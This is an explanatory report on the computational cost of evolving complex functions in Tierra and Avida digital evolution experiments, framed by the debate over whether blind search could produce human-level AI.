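# The computational cost of evolving complex functions in digital evolution experiments

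## The argument about blind search and how its cost is counted

Digital evolution studies evolution inside a computer. A researcher writes a short program that copies itself with occasional errors, and the copies, called digital organisms, compete for processor time and memory. Biologists use them because evolution in living things is usually too slow to watch. Neuroevolution, a related field, applies the same random changes and selection to artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. In both cases a computer executes every step of the search, so researchers can count the steps and compare the total with what evolved.

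That total has drawn interest outside biology because it bears on a dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) over whether engineers must understand intelligence to build it or could find it through a large enough search.

### The complexity brake and the reply from evolution

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that understanding the brain must come before human-level AI. Their essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, responded to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2045. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reconstructs the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. In its account, human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and the software could come from a detailed science of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building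 an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045. Duplicating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, which depends on brain science, and he thought research on building from scratch faced the same obstacle as neuroscience.

Allen and Greaves called that obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance in understanding is harder than the one before. Their main example is the brain, in a passage that Kling quotes at length in *The Complexity Brake*. A memory chip holds billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has refined each structure in the brain separately over millions of years. They present this evolutionary history as a reason for pessimism, and say that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more".

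AI Impacts objected that the essay's claims are all qualitative. Someone who knows only that progress is slow and that there is far to go can't tell whether the goal lies before or after a particular year. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) collects quantitative evidence of slowing progress in other fields. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept chips improving only by using vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad argues against a narrower claim than Kurzweil's date, that self-improving AI would accelerate until it far outstripped people, but he describes much the same mechanism as Allen and Greaves. Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam making a similar point,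 that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1.

Some replies deny that anyone needs this understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that engineers could scan a brain in enough detail and run the copy without understanding how it thinks any better than people understand their own thinking. Evolution suggests another such reply, that because natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding it, search plus computing power might produce it again.

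Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute versions of this idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, and they distinguish two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty is that if a blind process found intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and clever engineers will solve it by some method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the search itself. Only the second argument avoids the complexity brake, because the first still relies on engineers having good ideas. Shulman and Bostrom note that the evidence for this optimism about engineers has to come from somewhere other than evolution.

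Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the history of life on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Even if intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone able to ask how likely it is would live on a planet where it had arisen.

### One cost, two conclusions

Blind search generates variations at random, with no model of which changes are likely to help, but it doesn't have to try every possibility. Avida, the most widely used software for digital evolution, builds its organisms from 26 possible instructions, so there are 26^50, or about 5.6 × 10^70, different programs of just 50 instructions. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even if each had tested a different program, they would have covered a negligible fraction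 of the possibilities. Selection makes the search feasible by keeping what works, so that new variations build on it.

Even so, the search that led to human beings took an enormous amount of computation, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point), and FLOPS means such operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that re-running a billion years of nervous-system activity within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, when the fastest supercomputer of the time delivered 10^16. A later section examines this estimate in detail. For a sceptic, it means that search offers no way round the brake, since it replaces an unattainable amount of understanding with an unattainable amount of computation. A sceptic can add that organisms evolved in a real physical world,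 while an engineer would have to simulate a realistic one. The semiconductor figures also help the sceptic, because if better chips are themselves getting harder to invent, the brake applies to the "computing power" half of the reply too.

An optimist could argue that much of this computation was wasted, and Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons. Much of natural selection acted on things unrelated to intelligence, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Selection often worked against larger brains because they use energy and delay maturity, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, set tasks of gradually rising difficulty and use a simple artificial environment. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this might save "5 or 10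 or 25 orders of magnitude" but say they have little basis for even a rough estimate.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 5 orders are a factor of 100,000 and 25 are a factor of 10²⁵. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that pace, cutting the computation needed by 5 orders is equivalent to about 34 years of hardware progress, and cutting it by 25 orders to about 168 years.

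The sceptic treats the computation evolution used to produce intelligence as roughly what blind search requires, and the optimist treats it as an upper limit. These views don't strictly contradict each other. Which is nearer the truth depends on how much less computation is needed when someone designs the rewards, the starting point and the search method. Anyone can vary these in a computer, though not in the history of life.

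### Evolution with a record

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the Avida experiments to which much of this literature refers. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation, and competition that some variants win more often than others. Avida has all three, and the basic terms of biology apply to it with little change.

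An organism's genome is its sequence of instructions, and a genotype is one particular sequence. A mutation is a copying error. In the 2003 runs, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of turning into another one, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The 50-instruction ancestor therefore averaged 0.225 mutations per copy. The population is the set of organisms alive at one time, here 3,600, and it stays at that size because every newborn overwrites another organism. A generation is the time from an organism's birth to the birth of its offspring. Fitness is an organism's expected rate of reproduction, and selection is the process by which genotypes that reproduce faster leave more descendants and displace the rest. Chance also affects which organisms survive. In the Avida setup of *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*,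 a newborn replaces a random individual, regardless of that individual's fitness.

Experiments differ in what determines fitness. *Evolution* (Barton and Zuidema, 2003), a commentary on the Avida results, contrasts Avida with Tierra, an earlier system by Thomas Ray. A program in Tierra has no task except to copy itself, and it succeeds by doing so faster than its rivals, which is natural selection in the ordinary sense. Organisms in Avida must also copy themselves, but researchers choose a list of computational tasks and give extra processor time to any organism that performs one, so it reproduces faster. In most neuroevolution, the experimenter goes further, scoring each network on a task and copying the best.

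This difference matters a good deal for the dispute about the brake. A reward is information that enters the search from outside. The experiment's designers decide which abilities to reward and by how much, and they may draw on their understanding of the problem. An experiment with carefully graded rewards may need fewer computer steps partly because its designers had already done some of the work, which the count of steps does not include.

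Digital evolution still has a large advantage over fossils as evidence, which is its complete record. Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the final organisms "without any 'missing links'", and Barton and Zuidema remark that with the whole fossil history in the computer, it should be possible to understand this evolution in quantitative terms. They leave open whether anyone could predict how long a function such as EQU, the hardest logic function available in those runs, takes to evolve. *Phylotrack* (2024) describes software for keeping such records and lists complete and exact observability as a key benefit of computational methods.

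The other advantage is that the experiment can be repeated. Lenski and colleagues started each population in a given environment with a different random number, so that the mutations differed, and 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Because the 27 failures were also counted, we can estimate how often EQU evolves under those conditions. We have no such count of failures for the history of life on Earth, which is why Shulman and Bostrom's worry about observers has force.

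Keeping this record uses time and memory. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) compares a method that stores every individual that ever existed with one that frees memory as lineages die out. Neither is practical at the largest scale. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) covers simulations that run on a single wafer-sized chip, some of which reach upwards of a quadrillion (10^15) replication events. Its method instead puts marker bits in a 64-bit stretch of each genome, where new markers eventually overwrite old ones, and estimates the family tree from those that remain. This loss is tolerable when measuring the amount of computation, since a simple counter can total the births without storing the genealogy. Bugs can do more damage. Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, recalled in *Digital Evolution* that in the early days his team would run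 the system overnight and find in the morning that a programming error had sent evolution on a strange course.

### The units of cost

Researchers report the cost of these searches in several units, mostly because each experiment makes some things easy to count and others hard.

| Unit | What it counts | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual instruction | One step of a digital organism's simulated processor | Each one takes several or many steps of the real machine, depending on the software |
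| Machine operation | One step of the real processor | Processors differ in how much they do per step |
| FLOP | One floating-point addition or multiplication | Some computations hardly use any |
| Evaluation | One test of one candidate program or network | A test can be brief or very long |
| Genotype tested | One genome that got its chance to run | Longer genomes take more steps to run and copy |
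| Processor time | Hours on a given machine | Faster machines need fewer hours |

Avida also has its own unit, the update, in which each organism executes an average of 30 virtual instructions. The 2003 experiments ran populations of 3,600 for 100,000 updates, so each population executed about 10.8 billion instructions.

Those experiments also show why there is no fixed conversion between units of search effort, even within one system. Every population ran for the same number of updates. Populations tested 12.2 million genotypes on average under the full set of rewards and 21.5 million when only EQU was rewarded, because the organisms in the EQU-only populations tended to have smaller genomes and reproduce faster. Testing one genotype thus took about 890 virtual instructions in the first environment and about 500 in the second. Counting genotypes would suggest that the EQU-only populations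 searched nearly twice as much, although both groups executed about the same number of virtual instructions.

Converting the computation in an Avida run to FLOP is a worse problem, because Avida's organisms do logic on 32-bit strings, which involves no floating-point arithmetic. Any FLOP figure therefore rests on an assumed equivalence. Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain have the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 FLOPS for a very simple simulation of one neuron and 1.2 million for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically. More detailed models would add another three or four orders of magnitude, while models that treat groups of neurons together could cut two or three from the simplest figure. The computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second thus varies by eight to ten orders of magnitude, depending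 on how much detail turns out to matter.

Counting evaluations also leaves out how much computation each one takes. Shulman and Bostrom observe that testing the variants typically takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and a fitness test for intelligence might have to include brain development and learning. A thousand simulated childhoods would count the same as a thousand tests of a small network on a short task, despite requiring far more computation. Processor time includes all the computation but depends on the machine. Lenski and colleagues used a cluster of 64 Pentium III processors, and a modern computer would finish the same search in far less time, although the search would be no easier.

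### What "complex" means here

Barton and Zuidema define complex systems as those "whose function requires many interdependent parts". From here on, complexity means the number of parts that must work together. Allen and Greaves use the word differently in "complexity brake", where it refers to the amount of specialised knowledge needed to describe a brain. A structure with many interdependent parts might still be easy to describe if the parts are all alike.

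In Avida, a researcher can count the parts directly by replacing each instruction in a genome, one at a time, with one that does nothing and checking whether the function survives. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and losing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. This count is a minimum, because the method can miss parts that stand in for one another. For that reason, one evolved organism seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program that the team could write by hand.

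## Tierra: what self-replicating programs evolved without set tasks

Tierra rewards only copying, so its runs show how much computation evolution takes when the experimenter supplies a working organism and a set of rules but no list of useful abilities.

The biologist Thomas Ray first let Tierra run freely on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop. Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that most of the researchers he had consulted doubted the idea would work. A random change to a working program in ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. Ray therefore simulated a new kind of computer, with a machine language whose programs could survive random changes.

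### The rules of the simulated computer

Ray describes Tierra in full in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Tierra sets aside a block of real memory, called the soup, with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupies a stretch of the soup. An organism can write only to its own stretch and to one more that it requests for its offspring, but it can read and run the code of any other organism.

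Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which includes a numeric operand. Instructions in ordinary machine code often include them, which makes the set of possible instructions very large. Ray gives the example of Core War, a game in which programs compete for memory. Some versions of its language have only ten operations, but about 10^11 distinct instructions when operands are counted.

Tierra's programs have no numbers to specify where a jump should go, so they use addressing by template, an idea Ray borrowed from proteins, which interact when their shapes fit together. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed and serve as markers. A jump followed by the markers 0 0 0 1 goes to the nearest place in memory that has the opposite pattern, 1 1 1 0, which can be inside another organism.

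Two routines, the slicer and the reaper, handle competition. The slicer gives each organism a short turn on the processor, and the experimenter decides how the length of the turn depends on the organism's size. If all turns are equal, short programs have the advantage because they have less to copy. If turns are proportional to size, program length makes no difference in itself. Once organisms fill about 80% of the memory, the reaper starts killing those at the top of a queue, which newborns join at the bottom. Organisms move up the queue when their instructions produce errors, so badly broken programs tend to die sooner.

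Tierra flips one random bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 virtual instructions executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the copying rate alone, an 80-instruction organism has an error in roughly one of every 12 to 31 copies. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

Ray wrote the ancestor by hand to help him debug the simulator. It has 80 instructions, 48 of which are markers. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests that much memory, copies itself into it one instruction at a time, and then divides. The first copy takes 839 steps and later ones take 813, because the program measures itself only once. The copying loop takes 10 steps per instruction, so it accounts for about 800 of the 839 steps.

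A run thus begins with a working program, so it leaves out the computation needed to find a first replicator by chance, which a later section covers. Filling the soup with some 375 copies of the ancestor takes about 400,000 virtual instructions, and the rest of the run is evolution.

### Parasites within a few million instructions

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million virtual instructions. Ray shows that a single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor's copying code starts with the markers 1 1 0 0, and the organism's end has the markers 1 1 1 0. Flipping the third marker of the copying code makes the two patterns identical, so the search for the organism's end stops at the copying code. The organism measures its length as 45 instructions and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copying code.

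An offspring that lacks the copying code can't reproduce alone. If it is close enough to an intact organism, though, it finds and runs the neighbour's copying code. This parasite has far less to copy than its host, so it spreads faster in an environment that favours small programs, until hosts become scarce and the parasites die off too.

An arms race followed, over about a billion virtual instructions:

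- Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. A 51-instruction parasite, which differed from the 45-instruction one by the replacement of one instruction with seven, got round this resistance.
- Hyper-parasites turned the parasites' method against them. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control of the parasite's processor and reset its stored address and length, so that from then on the parasite copied the hyper-parasite. One example differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions.
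- Hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction, which left populations of close relatives. In these, organisms of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves.
- Cheaters, one of them only 27 instructions long, settled between these cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the next.

Ray programmed none of these relationships, and they are the best evidence that Tierra can produce something new without external rewards. They also took little computation to evolve, partly because each step reused existing code. The 45-instruction parasite has no function that the ancestor lacked, but it uses another program's copying code, which open access to memory made possible from the beginning.

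### Shorter programs, and where they got stuck

Ray also measured how efficiently the organisms copied themselves. He ran populations for 500 million virtual instructions at eight mutation rates, under selection for small size. Programs improved fastest without risking extinction when a copying error affected an organism about once in four generations. At higher rates, populations often died out. The best rate is close to the 0.225 mutations per copy in the 2003 Avida experiments.

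At the best rate, genomes shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30 after executing as few as 300 million virtual instructions. The smallest program copies itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, making it 5.75 times as fast. Even if every organism had been that fast from the start, 300 million steps would have allowed only about two million births, compared with the 12.2 million genotypes tested in each Avida population with the full set of rewards.

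The gain came mainly from the program's shorter length. An organism of 22 instructions has 3.6 times less to copy than the 80-instruction ancestor. It also takes 6.6 steps per instruction copied, including the steps for measuring itself, against about 10.5 for the ancestor, which is a further factor of 1.6. Ray's listing of the 22-instruction program has five markers, where the ancestor had 48, so markers account for 43 of the 58 lost instructions. Shortening the program was not trivial, since it still had to find its own beginning and end, but the ancestor had many instructions it could do without.

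Replicate runs, which differed only in their random numbers, ended with programs of different sizes. Some reached 22 instructions, while others stayed at 27 or 30 even when run much longer. Ray concluded that these had reached local optima, genotypes that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Because a run stuck at 30 instructions never reaches 22, however much computation it uses, a meaningful estimate of the computation needed requires repeated runs.

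Later results complicate this reading. Ray had by then built three more instruction sets, which *Four Artificial Worlds* (Ray, 1995) describes. In one of them he started eight populations from an 82-instruction ancestor, and *Complex Structures* (Ray, 1995) reports how each final program copied itself. The last column below multiplies size by steps per instruction.

| Final size (instructions) | Steps per instruction copied | Copies made per pass of the loop | Steps for a whole copy |
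| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 1 | 688 |
| 43 | 3.33 | 3 | 143 |
| 35 | 3.49 | 3 | 122 |
| 26 | 3.73 | 2 | 97 |
| 24 | 3.96 | 2 | 95 |
| 23 | 4.96 | 1 | 114 |
| 23 | 5.04 | 1 | 116 |
| 23 | 5.09 | 1 | 117 |
| 26 | 5.19 | 1 | 135 |

The larger programs are mostly more efficient per instruction copied, because they copy two or three instructions on each pass of the loop. Ray offers this as an alternative to the view that the larger programs had failed to improve, and it works for some of them. The 24-instruction program is faster than all three 23-instruction programs, so size alone is a poor measure of progress. But the 43-instruction program still takes 143 steps to reproduce, 50% more than the best program, and longer runs didn't appear to change where the populations ended up. If programs get equal processor turns, the total number of steps is what matters, and by that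 measure most of the eight populations got stuck with programs slower than the best.

### The unrolled loop

Copying several instructions per pass is a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. Ray first found it in a program present at the end of a run of 15 billion virtual instructions.

The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, subtracts one from a counter, checks whether the counter has reached zero, moves the read and write addresses forward, and jumps back to the start. Two of these six operations, the check and the jump, are overhead. The loop also passes over four markers after the check, so it takes 10 steps to copy each instruction.

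The evolved loop copies three instructions before it jumps back, so the three share one check and one jump. Each pass takes 18 steps, or six per instruction copied. The saving comes partly from this unrolling and partly from spending no steps on markers. The 22-instruction program also takes six steps per instruction copied, but with an ordinary loop.

The same organism also evolved a second trick, which slowed its unrolled loop but doubled its processor time. In that run, the slicer gave organisms processor time in proportion to the memory they had claimed. This organism has 36 instructions but claims room for 72 by doubling its measured length. The doubled counter then has to fall by two for every instruction copied, which adds three steps to each pass through the loop. Without those steps, copying would take five steps per instruction. With them, Ray puts the effective figure at three,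 after accounting for the doubled processor time.

Whether this counts as complexity depends on what one measures. Ray thinks it does. He argues that every component must be in place for the algorithm to work, and that evolution can't simply have duplicated a finished block, because the three repetitions have their operations in different orders. His listing labels one instruction in the loop as junk, so his first claim is a little too strong, but the loop still has more parts that depend on one another than the ancestor's loop.

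The organism as a whole is probably simpler than its ancestor by the definition this report uses, even though its loop is more intricate. Its genome is 36 instructions long, so at most 36 of them can be essential. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish counted the positions in the ancestor's 80-instruction genome where at least one mutation changes how the organism interacts with others, and found 62. The evolved loop also has the same function as the ancestor's, which is to copy a genome.

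The amount of computation needed to evolve the loop is also uncertain. Ray did not examine the long run in detail, so 15 billion is an upper limit on when the loop appeared. Four of the eight later populations also unrolled their loops, and they took about 400 generations to shrink. In that instruction set the work part of the loop has only two operations, whereas the lineage in the long run had to combine five. Unrolled loops evolved much more easily in the later populations, which fits the idea that functions with more parts take more computation to evolve, although the instruction sets also differ in other ways.

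Standish also tested whether complexity grew during a run of six billion virtual instructions. Longer organisms got proportionally longer turns, so length carried no penalty. Genomes grew from 80 to 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion virtual instructions, but complexity did not increase. He defined an organism's complexity by how few other genomes would behave the same way. The ancestor scored about 70 instructions, the highest of any organism he measured. The 45-instruction parasite scored 37, and a 397-instruction organism that appeared after 3.3 billion virtual instructions scored 34, so most of the added length was padding. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that the result depends on his definition of behaviour. Estimating complexity for 26 organisms took nearly eight years of processor time, far more than the evolution itself should have taken.

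In one experiment, a longer program did replace a shorter one because it reproduced faster. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, let an organism use several simulated processors at once and wrote an ancestor that used two. When they added only the basic commands for splitting and rejoining processors to the original instruction set, evolution never added a third or fourth processor. They then added four more instructions that made it easier to divide the copying between processors. After about 215 million clock cycles, organisms with four processors took over, reproducing in about 30% less time, and the dominant genome grew from 44 instructions to 52. By about a billion cycles it had shrunk to 40, entirely by dropping unused instructions. Evolution found the four-processor improvement only after people supplied a better set of instructions.

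### What this cost in processor time

Ray (1991) reports in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that a laptop with a 20 MHz processor executed over 12 million virtual instructions per hour, and that the minicomputers and mainframes he used for long runs executed about a million per minute. These speeds give the following running times for his results, with the laptop times as upper limits.

| Result | Virtual instructions | Laptop | Minicomputer or mainframe |
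| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First parasites | A few million | Under half an hour | A few minutes |
| Genomes of 22–30 instructions | 300 million | 25 hours | 5 hours |
| Arms race up to cheaters | 1 billion | 3.5 days | 17 hours |
| End of the run with the unrolled loop | 15 billion | 52 days | 10 days |

Ray states that the 5.75-fold gain takes "a few hours of real time", which fits the larger machines. The runs needed little computation even by 1991 standards. The longest executed 15 billion virtual instructions, only about 40% more than the 10.8 billion executed by a single Avida population in 2003.

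Each Tierran instruction, however, took up to 6,000 clock cycles on a 20 MHz processor, which goes through 72 billion cycles in an hour. Böge and Koch (1999) explain part of the reason in *A Processor for Artificial Life Simulation*. Every jump has to search memory for a matching pattern, and a request for memory may first require killing other organisms to make room. In their hardware design, an instruction that does nothing takes two internal steps and a request for memory takes 64. Ray had expected a purpose-built machine to run about a hundred times faster than his software, but Böge and Koch's attempt, with the programmable chips of 1999, ran far slower than the software did on ordinary processors.

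## Avida: how the EQU function evolved and what it cost

Avida began as an attempt to get Tierra's organisms to do something other than copy themselves. *Avida*, a 2009 chapter on the software by Ofria, Bryson and Wilke, traces it to 1992, when Adami wanted digital organisms to solve mathematical problems by whatever method they evolved. He monitored the numbers that each Tierran program read and returned, and if an output was the sum of two inputs, he gave that program extra processor time. If the bonus was larger than the time the calculation took, the organism had time left over for reproduction. Adami got some simple tasks to evolve this way, but Tierra limited what he could study, so in 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to build a new system. Avida's best-known result is the evolution of EQU, which Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami reported in 2003.

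### The organism and its grid

An Avida organism is a program running on its own small simulated computer. Its genome is a circular sequence of instructions, so the processor returns to the first instruction after the last. The processor has three registers, AX, BX and CX, which each hold one 32-bit string, and two stacks for storing more strings. The organism reads strings from the environment and outputs results to it. In the standard version that Ofria and colleagues describe, four pointers mark positions in memory. One marks the instruction to execute, two mark where the organism is reading and writing as it copies itself, and the fourth is used for jumps. Because each organism has its own memory, it can't run a neighbour's copying code as Tierra's parasites did.

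Like Tierra, Avida uses template addressing and instructions without operands, but a marker can change what the instruction before it does. For example, when the marker nop-A follows the instruction nand, the processor writes the NAND of the strings in BX and CX to AX. The processor can execute any sequence of instructions, so a mutation may make a program useless but never invalid.

Lenski and colleagues wrote the ancestor by hand. Of its 50 instructions, 15 do the copying. The other 35 repeat a single marker that has no effect, so new code can evolve there without damaging the copying routine. The ancestor executes 189 virtual instructions to produce an offspring, or about 3.8 per instruction copied, compared with more than 10 for Tierra's ancestor.

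The 3,600 organisms live on a grid, one to a cell. A newborn is placed at random in its parent's cell or one of the eight around it and kills the organism there, so a better genotype has to spread outward cell by cell. Copying errors affect single instructions, but a genome also sometimes divides unevenly, which deletes or duplicates several instructions at once.

### Rewards for nine functions

Each organism receives processor time in proportion to its genome length times its merit. Merit is the product of the rewards for the logic functions the organism performs. The reward for a function is 2^n, where n is the smallest number of NAND operations that can produce it.

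| Function | Returns 1 where | NANDs needed | Merit multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one of them is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | they differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | they are equal | 5 | 32 |

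An organism can earn each reward only once in its lifetime, and only if all 32 bits of its output are correct. Because a logic function applies the same rule to every bit position, each output tests that rule 32 times at once.

The reward for EQU alone multiplies an organism's processor time by 32, whereas Ray's fastest Tierran copier improved 5.75-fold in total. An organism that performs all nine functions has 2^25 (about 34 million) times the ancestor's merit. But merit only matters relative to the rest of the population, so once every organism performs all nine functions, none has an advantage from them. The population always executes an average of 30 virtual instructions per organism per update, so a reward shifts processor time between organisms without adding to the total. A run therefore takes the same number of virtual instructions whatever evolves in it.

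Avida also allocates processor time in proportion to genome length. A genome twice as long takes roughly twice as long to copy but gets twice the processor time, so genomes can grow with little disadvantage. In Tierra, by contrast, populations under selection for small size lost well over half of their instructions.

### Building EQU from NAND

The only logic operator among the 26 instructions is nand, so an organism has to build EQU from NAND operations. Lenski and colleagues showed by exhaustive search that this takes at least five. One way to do it starts from the definition of EQU as "both inputs are 1, or both are 0". The last four columns give the result for each pair of inputs.

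| Step | Operation | Result | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A NAND A | NOT A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B NAND B | NOT B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A NAND B | NAND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | step 1 NAND step 2 | OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | step 3 NAND step 4 | EQU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every intermediate result here is a rewarded function. An organism that returned the results of steps 1, 3 and 4 would earn 2 × 2 × 8 = 32, the same as for EQU alone. Another way to compute EQU in five operations is to build XOR from four NANDs and then invert it.

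The organism also has to read two inputs, keep them available for later steps, store intermediate results in its few registers and stacks, and return the final string. The shortest EQU program that the team could write has 19 instructions, up to 14 of which handle this movement of data. That program can't copy itself.

A random sequence of 19 instructions has about one chance in 8 × 10^26 of matching a particular 19-instruction program that performs EQU. Discover (2005) reported the odds against evolving EQU by random mutation alone as about one in a thousand trillion trillion, the same figure rounded. These odds overstate the difficulty, since many other programs also perform EQU. Still, all 50 populations together tested only about 6 × 10^8 genotypes, and no single mutation of the ancestor produces even the simplest of the nine functions.

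### Twenty-three routes to EQU

Within 100,000 updates, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues counted the steps on the line of descent to EQU in each of these populations, where a step is a birth in which the offspring differs genetically from its parent. The counts ranged from 51 to 721. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, because the ancestor already had three of the instructions needed.

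In the 23 lineages that evolved EQU, the parent of the first organism to perform it could already do between four and all eight of the other functions, with a median of seven. Each of the eight was missing from at least one of these parents. When the team rewarded EQU alone, none of 50 populations evolved it.

The final step itself was small. In 19 populations, a single mutation separated the first organism to perform EQU from its parent, and in the other four, two mutations did. The changes included replaced instructions, insertions, a small duplication and even deletions. They usually did some damage as well:

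- In 20 of the 23 populations, the final step destroyed at least one function that the parent had.
- In 13 it made copying less efficient.
- In 20 it would have lowered fitness overall if EQU had carried no reward.

The reward of 32 was large enough to outweigh these losses. With a smaller reward, some of these mutations would probably have died out, so the success rate of 23 in 50 depends on the team's choice of rewards as well as on the difficulty of EQU.

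The evolved programs needed 17 to 43 instructions to perform EQU, with a median of 28, compared with 19 in the hand-written program. When EQU appeared, whole genomes ranged from 49 to 356 instructions, and most had already grown longer than the ancestor's 50.

### One lineage step by step

Lenski and colleagues followed one of the 23 populations in detail. EQU first appeared in it at step 111, in update 27,450. The 111 steps contained 121 mutations, since eight of the steps involved two or three at once. Forty-five steps raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Helpful steps were much more common than helpful mutations are in general, because this lineage eventually outcompeted the others.

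Thirteen of the 45 helpful steps gave the organism a logic function that its parent lacked, and in six of these it gained a harder function but lost a simpler one.

Of the 18 harmful steps, 15 reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have survived because a helpful mutation soon followed in the same genome. Two others reduced it by more than half. One of these disrupted copying, and the next mutation, at a distant place in the genome, removed the harm. The other, at step 110, destroyed the NAND function. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, and one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU.

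EQU might have arisen in spite of the damage to NAND. To test this, the team reversed the mutation from step 110 in the first organism that performed EQU. EQU disappeared, so the mutation that damaged NAND was necessary for EQU in that genome. Losing NAND halved the organism's merit. The next mutation multiplied merit by 32 because it produced EQU, and divided it by 4 because it destroyed AND. Together the two mutations raised merit fourfold, but the organism between them reproduced at less than half its parent's rate.

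In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before the final step was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

The first organism to perform EQU needed 35 instructions for it. Eight came from the ancestor and 27 had evolved since, all but one of them before any organism in the lineage performed EQU. Of the 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The search for EQU was therefore largely the same as the search for simpler functions, and the computation used in a run covers both.

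### The cost in virtual instructions

The number of virtual instructions in a run follows from the population size, the average per update and the number of updates.

| Quantity | Calculation | Virtual instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One population, whole run | 3,600 × 30 × 100,000 | 1.08 × 10^10 |
| All 50 populations | × 50 | 5.4 × 10^11 |
| Per population that evolved EQU | ÷ 23 | 2.3 × 10^10 |
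| Case study, up to the first EQU | 3,600 × 30 × 27,450 | 3.0 × 10^9 |

The 2.3 × 10^10 per success is an upper estimate, because every run continued to 100,000 updates whether or not EQU had evolved. In the case study, nearly three quarters of the computation came after EQU evolved. The lineage took another 233 steps in that time and ended up performing all nine functions.

Stopping each successful run as soon as EQU evolved would have reduced the total by less than half. The 27 populations that failed to evolve EQU executed 2.9 × 10^11 virtual instructions, or 1.3 × 10^10 for each success. If all 23 successful runs had evolved EQU as early as the case study population and stopped there, the total would have been about 1.6 × 10^10 per success. The case study's figure of 3 × 10^9 is lower because it leaves out the failures, and nobody starting a run knows whether it will succeed.

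Each run tried an average of 12.2 million genotypes, or about 27 million across all runs for every run that evolved EQU. The average run tried a fraction of about 2 × 10^-64 of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genotypes of 50 instructions.

The number of births is harder to estimate. If every organism reproduced at the ancestor's speed, a run would last 15,873 generations and produce about 57 million births. Roughly a fifth of the ancestor's copies contain at least one mutation, so those births would include about 11.6 million mutants, close to the 12.2 million genotypes that the team counted. But evolved organisms can reproduce at very different speeds. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* describes later Avida experiments with the same population size and number of updates, in which runs lasted from about 500 to 100,000 generations, with a mean of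 12,423.

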